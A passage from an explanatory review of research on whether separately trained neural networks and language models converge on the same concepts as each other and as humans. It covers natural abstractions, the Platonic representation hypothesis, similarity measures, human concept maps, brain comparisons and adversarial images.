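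Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by calculating the errors for a coarser quantity, whether most of the flips in a batch are heads. They use two batches of 1,000 flips and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one batch still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly from nearly fair coins. Mediation holds exactly, so by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

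How we divide the observations also matters. If Alice treated each of the 1,000 flips as a separate part of the world, redundancy would fail badly, because a single flip reveals little about the bias. Grouping the flips into large batches makes the bias close to natural.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to learners that already make the same predictions. A learner with the concept *green* and another with *grue* disagree about emeralds that nobody has examined, so the theorem does not cover these two learners. It also guarantees only that Bob's latent variable contains the information in Alice's. It does not show that Bob, or any learner produced by evolution or training, would use a natural latent.

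Lang and colleagues call such a proof a selection theorem, and in 2023 they pointed out that the hypothesis had none. Nor had anyone proved that natural abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional. Wentworth had written that low dimensionality was "basically proven", but he later conceded that this was too strong. The 2025 paper gives informal reasons to expect selection. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the relationship between two parts of the world, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest quantity that the learner can recover from either part, so it should suit a learner that must cope with missing or misleading inputs. These reasons are plausible, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training favours natural latents.

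Information can also be present in a form that nobody can use. Lang and colleagues give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, like those used in cryptography. Its output contains all the information in its input, so an information-theoretic test would treat the two as equivalent. If a machine's concept of a tree were related to ours in this way, it would count as the same concept, but we could not in practice translate it. People who hope that shared concepts will make machines easier to understand need a stronger kind of convergence, in which translation is also easy. Wentworth agreed that the theory did not explain when translation would be easy.

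Another problem is that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their two positions contain redundant information, because either one reveals the side. But if one describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy is gone, because the distance reveals nothing about the side. Wentworth responded that physics supplies a preferred division, into small neighbouring patches of space and time, because influences travel locally. One of his critics doubted that this would be enough, since physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's reply works better for learners that see the world through eyes or cameras, which already receive it in local patches, than for learners that receive only text.

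The early theorems also dealt mostly with infinite limits. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" concerns a chain of variables, each of which depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the start of the chain can't grow along the way or fall below zero, so it must approach some fixed level. Far enough along, whatever information is left passes from link to link with almost no loss. But most useful concepts apply at shorter distances, which the theorem doesn't cover. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* gave an unfavorable assessment of his technical ideas. In response, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. The 2025 paper makes progress on this problem by providing error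 bounds.

### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) attacks the hypothesis more directly, arguing that when learners converge, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*, however long it watches the same scene as one with a colour camera. A tarantula won't form the concept *Bulgaria*, even if someone plays it lectures on Bulgarian history. Defenders of the hypothesis can exclude such cases by requiring learners to have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. But with all these conditions added, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

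The essay uses a simple game to isolate the effect of goals. A player sees a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white at random, and can move a cursor to flip the colour of any pixel. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white pixel around the rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. If both must use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*, and the second *rim* and *middle*. With unlimited memory, neither would need these concepts, because each could store a separate instruction for every pixel.

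In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepts that learners' environments must match, but says their senses and goals need not. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they formed concepts of both once their science was good enough. On this view, the hypothesis concerns learners with broad abilities, and weaker learners will use only some of the natural abstractions. A sufficiently powerful learner could in principle do without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. The defender says it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose learners in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

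The pixel game has no redundant information for a learner to find, because the pixels start out black or white at random and seeing one doesn't help predict the others. The concept *top half* comes entirely from the scoring rule. The game does show that goals shape concepts where the world has no useful summary, and human social categories might partly arise this way.

If both players share a board, however, each must predict what the other will do, so the first player has a reason to learn *rim* and *middle* even though these concepts earn it no points. Similarly, a concept that at first mattered only to one species can become useful to any learner that has to deal with that species. A machine that works among people would have a reason to learn what they consider fair, even if it did not care about fairness.

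### Convergence from shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay posted in May on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this criticism but proposes a weaker hypothesis that still predicts a good deal of agreement. It compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. These animals had very different ancestors, but all three needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and they evolved much the same shape. That shape also depended on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks. By analogy, learners under similar pressures in similar environments will form similar concepts, but a change in the learner may change those concepts.

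The most general pressure is to save resources by compressing information. A full physical description of an apple would need around 10^25 numbers, but a learner that treats it as a single object often needs only a few, such as its position and momentum. Every physical learner has limited resources, so according to the essay, even aliens should discover objects, arithmetic and causes. If they lived at roughly our scale, they would probably also have concepts such as *container*, *tool* and *agent*. They would acquire *money* and *promise* only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. A learner therefore needs more in common with us to acquire concepts that are more closely tied to human life.

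The essay's main evidence that convergence can be fragile comes from images designed to mislead classifiers. Networks that had to classify each picture consistently at several resolutions agreed with people much more closely on these images. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the learner's design as well as the data.

Some readers doubted that the two hypotheses differ. One commented beneath *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. Wings do recur because of how air behaves, but the laws of flight do not determine how many wings an animal has or what they are made of. Another reader suggested that only two pressures should count as universal, the need to predict well and the need to use time and space efficiently. If learners must share more than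 these pressures to agree, their agreement is weaker evidence about the world.

Both hypotheses predict that similar learners in similar environments will agree, so the measured similarity between today's networks can't show which is right. A better test would keep the environment fixed and vary the learners' senses, goals, architecture and memory. If the learners still formed the same concepts, and agreed even on cases designed to make them disagree, their agreement would more likely come from the world. If equally capable learners formed different concepts when their goals or architecture changed, that would favour the convergent hypothesis. Researchers would need to decide in advance how capable a learner must be, or defenders of natural abstractions could dismiss every failure by saying the learner was too weak.

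It would also help to know which abstractions an environment contains before any learner has studied it. Wentworth originally planned to build what he called an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that would find the natural abstractions in a simulated world and eventually in the real one. Researchers could then check whether different learners used the abstractions it found. In 2023, almost two years after he announced the plan, Lang and colleagues noted that no major empirical test had yet been done.

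### The things people care about

Even if the hypothesis is true, learners may not converge on human values. Wentworth distinguishes people's values from the things those values are about, which he calls the inputs to human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the exact state of every particle. He thinks these inputs are very likely natural abstractions, and has put the probability that both this and the hypothesis are true at 85 per cent or more. He is less sure that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can vary widely between distant cultures.

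A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes *tree* from *justice*. A concept is easier to recover from the world if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. Justice may have a natural core in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, since any group of cooperating agents must deal with cheats. But human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently. It is even harder to say whether *good* is a natural abstraction.

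## Do separately trained networks form the same representations?

The theorem on natural latents shows when someone could recover one learner's concepts from another's, but not which concepts training will produce. To find that out, researchers train networks separately and compare their internal activity on the same inputs.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tested an easy case. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four got about 59 per cent of the test images right. They paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the networks shared many features but each had some that the other lacked. Groups of units often carried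 the same information even when single units did not match. For example, one network might spread its information about faces over six units and another over five.

Nine years later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different architectures, objectives and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues also showed vision models images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those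 of the vision models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests three causes of convergence. When a network must handle many tasks, fewer representations will work, because each task rules some out. A network with more capacity is more likely to find the best representation, if there is a single best one. And a bias towards simple functions, which the paper predicts will be stronger in larger networks, narrows the range further. The experiments with coloured shapes and digits support the first cause, since networks with more tasks in common became more alike. But none of the three guarantees that networks will converge on reality, since a simple rule that suits many tasks may still identify wolves by the snow around them.

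Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time, and represents two observations a and b so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of all moments but in 80 per cent of moments close to a lightning flash. The ratio is 8, so a network trained on pictures gives rain and lightning a similarity of log 8. If the words "rain" and "lightning" occur together as often as the events do, a network trained on text learns the same number. Real observations don't match events this closely. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and people write more about lightning than about drizzle. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain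 different information.

### Two measures and five pictures

Two networks may use lists of different lengths to represent the same input, so researchers usually compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, one finds the k inputs that lie closest to it in each network, counts how many appear in both sets, and divides by k. The score is the average over all the inputs:

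overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two networks. Suppose a vision model processes five photographs, a language model processes their captions, and each model represents each input as a single number.

| Input | Vision model | Language model | Nearest in vision model | Nearest in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
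| Dog | 1 | 2 | Cat | Wolf |
| Wolf | 4 | 3 | Sledge | Dog |
| Sledge | 5 | 7 | Wolf | Car |
| Car | 8 | 9 | Sledge | Sledge |

With k = 1, the models give the same nearest neighbour only for the cat and the car, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. With k = 2, the pairs of neighbours differ only for the wolf, whose neighbours are the sledge and the dog in the vision model but the dog and the cat in the language model. The overlap rises to (1 + 1 + ½ + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9.

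A larger k makes the test easier and raises the score that unrelated models would get by chance, which is k/(n−1), or 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2 in this example. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, which puts chance at about 0.01. Their highest score between vision and language was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours on average. That score is far above chance but far below 1, and they left open whether the gap below 1 was noise or a real difference.

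The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each network, one subtracts the average representation and then fills a table with the similarity of every pair of inputs, found by multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the results. If K and L are the two networks' tables, then linear CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

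The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a representation does not change it. For the five pictures it is 0.91, because both models put the animals towards one end and the vehicles towards the other. The same two models can score 0.4 or 0.91, depending on the measure.

### Scores that rise by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated networks can have a high CKA. When each list of numbers has many more entries than there are inputs, unrelated lists tend to be almost perpendicular. Each network's table then has large values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero everywhere else, so the tables of two unrelated networks look alike. Wider networks have longer lists, so they get higher scores.

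Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks allow 1,024 comparisons, and the highest score will probably be high by luck. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations are not converging.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each image went with a random caption. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many such shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, a raw score s becomes

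(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would thus become 0.2.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

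Shuffling does not remove every source of misleading similarity. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones and more neighbours in common, 59 per cent against 44. Networks of similar design probably process the same text in similar ways even with random weights. That similarity depends on the real pairing of inputs, so the shuffling correction would not remove it. This is less of a problem when comparing image and text models, because they receive different inputs.

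In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap depends only on each input's surroundings and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the inputs and depends on how similar they are. To separate the two, You and colleagues used a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined the inputs with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two networks had in common. In the example above, both models link cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to sledge and sledge to car, so they share all four links, although the lengths are 1, 3, 1 and 3 in the vision model and 2, 1, 4 and 2 in the language model.

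You et al. also tested 204 pairs of models, and every pair shared more links than expected by chance. Pairs with higher neighbour overlap nearly always had higher link overlap too (a rank correlation of 0.97). So networks group inputs similarly across the whole collection, as well as within small neighbourhoods.

Distances match much less closely between separately trained networks. You et al. gave a shared neighbour or link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. The scores kept 83 to 86 per cent of their original value under a lenient version of this rule, but only about 6 per cent under a much stricter one. A large drop was to be expected, since the strict version removes almost two-thirds of the credit for a 1 per cent difference in length. The shrinking advantage of more capable models as the rule became stricter is more telling, because that advantage should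 have lasted if these models were converging on one geometry.

### How fine the agreement is

These results all come from the same set of 1,024 images and captions, and in a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With more candidates, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The overlap between the two models' neighbours at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the harder test does not explain the whole drop.

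When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent of items, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Image and text models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The same pattern appeared in a standard set of labelled photographs, where CKA between image and text models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level for pairs of vision models, while a measure that ranks all the distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

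Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues had reported, in which better language models resembled vision models more. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, November 2026) traced much of this change to the captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity to the vision model. The overlap between images and text reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between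 models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so they found the trend again only for broad categories.

Another problem is that each caption mentions only part of a scene, which lowers the scores. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of the same scene to estimate the size of this effect. With single captions, a sentence model with 22 million parameters matched a vision model better than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After correction for the missing information, it fell behind every model in one family of language models on a set of video clips. Rankings based on single captions therefore partly reflect how sensitive each model is to wording.

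If image and text models had the same structure in enough detail, someone could match pictures to captions by lining up the two structures, without seeing any correct pairs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on five datasets in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*. It worked on one collection of everyday photographs and failed on the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. A few correct pairs can make up for much of the mismatch between the structures, but the failures support the warning from critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis that shared information may still be hard to translate.

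This mixture of agreement and disagreement may arise because networks represent the same attributes but weight them differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as *furry* or *four-legged*. If two networks represent a wolf with the same attributes but different weights, the wolf will have similar neighbours in both networks, at different distances. Bangachev et al. tested this by rewriting each representation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The rewritten versions often matched across image and text models better than the originals. Common English words also matched better than rare ones, as one would expect if networks had noisier estimates of words that appeared less often in their training data.

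On this account, separately trained networks share something close to concepts, since an attribute is a way of grouping cases. But the evidence is indirect. Rewriting a representation with only a few directions also discards detail, and networks agree more easily on coarse features than on fine ones.

### Learners with different eyes

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of the fixed-environment test of natural abstractions. They used world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They trained predictors of the same basic design on five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each predictor received its images through a different pretrained vision network.

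When the vision networks were transformers, the predictors mostly became more alike over the first ten rounds of training. This similarity did not come only from the vision networks, because the predictors usually started out less alike than the vision networks were. A predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional network, remained different from the rest.

The ResNet predictor planned badly on most of the tasks, so a defender of natural abstractions could argue that it was too weak to count. In the maze, however, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three predictors with transformer vision networks that resembled the reference model much more closely. The comparison would favour those three because they used larger versions of the reference model's own vision network, but the ResNet predictor was also the outlier in most tasks when the researchers chose other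 references. Learners of similar ability in the same environment therefore seem to have formed different representations because their vision networks worked differently. That fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis better than the natural abstraction hypothesis, although a single convolutional network is a very small sample.

The researchers also tested whether the predictors' parts were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, the combined predictors succeeded between 72 and 90 per cent of the time. In a harder task, which required getting past a wall, they succeeded between 0 and 64 per cent of the time. The combination that always failed came from two predictors that each succeeded more than half the time on their own.

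### Similar representations, different uses

Usama and Chang compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that their representations were more alike on problems that few models solved, where the average CKA was 0.90, than on problems that most solved, where it was 0.83. If networks converged because they represented the world accurately, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Each group had only about 200 problems and each representation contains thousands of numbers, which would inflate both figures. But it would inflate them by similar amounts, and neighbour overlap showed the same difference. Mathematics was the exception, with an average CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

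Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe could first detect whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.88 before that point and 0.27 after it. They infer that the models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives 0.92 for deep layers. Late layers must also prepare output in each model's own vocabulary, which could make them differ even if the reasoning were the same.

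The deletion experiment gives the inference some support, because removing the information that a shared probe relied on changed few of the models' answers. Two models that group cases the same way but use the groups differently share only part of a concept.

### What the representations are about

Even a perfect similarity score would not show what the matching representations stand for. Two networks that had learned to detect snow could represent ordinary photographs of wolves almost identically, though neither had the concept *wolf*. Landau and Keren raise this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Similarity scores compare one network's activity with another's, whereas a claim about reality concerns how that activity relates to the world. They think the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

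*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that representations cannot converge on a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, because such a model is not itself a representation. This objection seems easier to answer, because in the idealised proof the networks share a table of similarities that matches how often events occur together, and a representation can match such statistics without being the same kind of thing.

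The harder problem, which Fodor raised, is what makes an internal state stand for wolves and not for snow. One influential answer is that a state stands for whatever it evolved to track. The philosopher Donald Davidson devised a case that challenges this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate behaves just as the person would, but it has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts are about nothing. Neural networks did not evolve either, so they raise the same problem. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, replies that learning, like evolution, can determine what a state stands for. On his account, a state comes to stand for something once it has reliably helped the system to succeed, so the duplicate would begin to have thoughts about the world as it learned from its surroundings.

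Under Shea's account, researchers can ask which feature of the world explains a network's successes and failures, and which other parts of the network use a given internal state. For example, a network that relies on snow to recognize wolves will miss a wolf on grass. Steering a network, or joining its layers to another's, comes closer to answering these questions than a similarity score, because both methods show what the rest of the network does with a state.

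The scores also mainly test concepts of visible things, because most of the comparisons pair photographs with captions. Huh and colleagues concede that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and fairness is similarly hard to photograph. Researchers can compare how two language models represent fairness, but those models usually learned the concept from much of the same human writing.

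## Do machines' everyday concepts match ours?

Comparing a network with a person requires a different method from comparing two networks, because nobody can write out a person's representation of a wolf as a list of numbers. Psychologists infer how people organise concepts from many small choices, and they can give a model the same choices.

### Turning choices into a map

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object changes which features are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third object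 is wine.

An algorithm turns these choices into a map by giving each object a score of zero or more on each of several dimensions, such as *animal* or *manufactured*. To find the similarity s of two objects, one multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that someone chooses i and j as the most similar pair among i, j and k is then

P(i, j) = e^s(i,j) / [e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)]

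Suppose the suit scores 2 on *manufactured* and the car scores 1, while the flamingo scores only on *animal*. The suit and the car have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 0, so about 79 per cent of people should pick the flamingo as the odd one out. The algorithm starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until the predicted choices fit the real ones as well as possible. It also favours scores of zero, which makes each dimension easier to interpret.

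The map can also predict choices that nobody has made. This is useful because THINGS, a standard collection of 1,854 everyday objects, has about a billion possible triplets. In a small example from *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers used most of the 3,600 judgements to place 30 items in three dimensions. The resulting map predicted 75 per cent of the remaining judgements, which was also how often people agreed with each other.

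The human map of THINGS rests on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* summarises work by Du and colleagues, who built similar maps from the choices of two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. These maps strongly resembled the human one and had recognisable dimensions, such as *animal-related*. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tested how well the representations of another model, LLaMA3-70B, predicted people's choices. Their accuracy was below the limit set by people's agreement with each other, which is about 68 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The model differed from people on some visual dimensions, perhaps because the people had judged photographs and the model had only words.

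### Which models have the most human-like maps?

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, which are mostly weights. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car, by choosing which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers, then shifted, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. They scored the fit as

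R² = 1 − (squared distance that remains / total squared spread of the human map)

A score of 1 means that the two maps coincide.

Larger models had more human-like maps (a correlation of 0.45), as did models trained on more text (0.33). But larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Studdiford and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. A positive coefficient means the feature is associated with a more human-like map.

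| Feature of the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.13 |
| Wider processing layers | +0.049 |
| Longer lists of numbers in its representations | +0.048 |
| Longer maximum input | +0.042 |
| More attention heads (parts that relate words to one another) | −0.045 |
| Pretraining on images as well as text | −0.102 |

Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text had a detectable effect of its own. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from requests paired with good answers. It drew objects in the same category closer together and pushed different categories apart. Some of this effect may have nothing to do with concepts, because a model without this training tends to continue a text instead of answering the question, and unreliable answers would add noise to its map. The study is also correlational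 and included few models trained on images, so the negative coefficient for image training is weak evidence.

More capable models tended to have more human-like maps. The maps' scores correlated at 0.74 with results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, though some open models with much lower results had more human-like maps than GPT-5.4. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Much of how people organise everyday objects must therefore be recoverable from fairly simple patterns in word use.

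The models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They also did better on concrete, typical examples than on words with several meanings.

### Abstract words and emotions

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), Hong, Shao and Feng also found that living things were a weak point. They had 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including space, causality, emotion and animacy. Larger models gave more human-like ratings on eight of the ten dimensions, but showed no detectable improvement on emotion or animacy. The relationships between dimensions were also closer to those in people's ratings in the larger models. The ranking by size relies on outside estimates, and newer models may not follow the trend.

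A request for a rating specifies which dimension the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared such requests with open questions. The researchers asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For *art*, a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did.

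The researchers then checked whether people and models used each category for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, the best model's correlation with people was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78.4 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8 per cent when listing properties freely. Larger models were better at rating words but not at listing properties.

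These ceilings come from comparing one group's average with another's, so a single person would also fall short of them. But that does not explain why the same models came so much closer to the ceiling in one task than in the other. The models seem to have much of the relevant information but not to use it as people do unless something prompts them to. Similarly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the most equal division when given a menu but rarely devised one themselves.

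Post-training may have opposite effects on different measures of human-likeness. In the listing task, models with only pretraining were moderately closer to people than instruction-tuned models were, the reverse of the result for objects. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models needed worked examples, which may have influenced their answers.

For emotions, the main difference is that models separate the concepts more sharply than people do when rating everyday scenes. *Too Categorical to be Human* also tested whether a simple classifier could identify a scene's emotion from the ratings alone. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Each human figure averages fewer than four ratings, which adds noise, but the researchers checked that noise did not account for their results.

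The models' views of what separates one emotion from another also matched their own ratings better than people's did. When asked which questions, such as how pleasant or effortful a situation was, best distinguished two emotions, people gave answers that had almost no relation to the differences in their own ratings (a correlation of 0.06). For the most consistent model, the correlation was 0.55. The models' emotion concepts thus work more like definitions than people's do.

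This pattern forms mostly before a model is trained to be an assistant. In versions of OLMo 3 saved during training, ratings already varied little within each emotion after pretraining. The separation between emotions increased most during a later stage, when the model trained on reasoning-heavy texts, and changed little in post-training.

### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can also compare models with brain activity. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, give the same text to a model, and fit a linear formula that predicts the activity from the model's representations. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's brain score. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies, 22 of which used this method. They found that larger models tended to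 have higher brain scores, and took this as support for the Platonic hypothesis that capable systems converge on a shared model of reality.

However, larger models also have longer lists of numbers, which give the formula more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, did almost as well as models trained on billions. Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6 per cent, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

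Models with similar brain scores can also organise meaning differently. Hong and colleagues recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to the recordings. They used the word ratings to explain how the speaker's brain activity predicted the listeners'. Ratings from every model, even GPT-3.5, worked about as well overall as human ratings. But the ten dimensions contributed in different patterns across brain regions and over time, and a classifier could distinguish each model's pattern from the human one. Animacy differed most. Emotion overlapped least with the human ratings, and the overlap did not increase with model size.

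### Images that expose different concepts

These comparisons all use ordinary objects, words and situations, for which many different concepts would give the same answers. Adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misclassify them, can reveal differences between concepts. The alterations are often too small for people to notice. In a well-known 2015 example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that a network classified it as a gibbon.

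To make such an image, an attacker calculates whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the score for *gibbon*, then changes every value a little in the direction that raises the score. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If each change raises the score by only 0.0001, together they raise it by about 15.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces adversarial examples to the number of dimensions along which an image can vary while staying in the same category. It argues that this number is much higher for networks than for people. The number of images in a category grows exponentially with its dimensions. If an image could take ten distinguishable steps along each dimension, a category with 20 dimensions would contain 10^20 images and one with 1,000 would contain 10^1000. Almost every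 image the network called a panda would then be one that no person would call a panda. Ordinary photographs would not reveal this, because they come from the small region where the network's concept and the human one agree.

A network's concept may reflect a real regularity even when it differs from people's. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks use faint patterns in photographs that predict the right label but that people do not rely on.

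Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed an image classifier's input to make its errors more like human ones. They gave the network several copies of each picture, each shrunk to a different resolution and enlarged again, with random noise added at each step. The network also combined predictions from several of its layers. A faint pattern that misleads a network at full resolution may disappear when the picture shrinks, so someone trying to fool the network has to change the picture at several scales at once. The changes that still altered the network's answer tended to look to people like the new category.

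*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the network was less resistant to attack than it first appeared, since attacks adapted to the defense succeeded much more often than the original ones. Even real resistance would not guarantee that a network has human concepts, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* states.

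### Inferring values from behaviour

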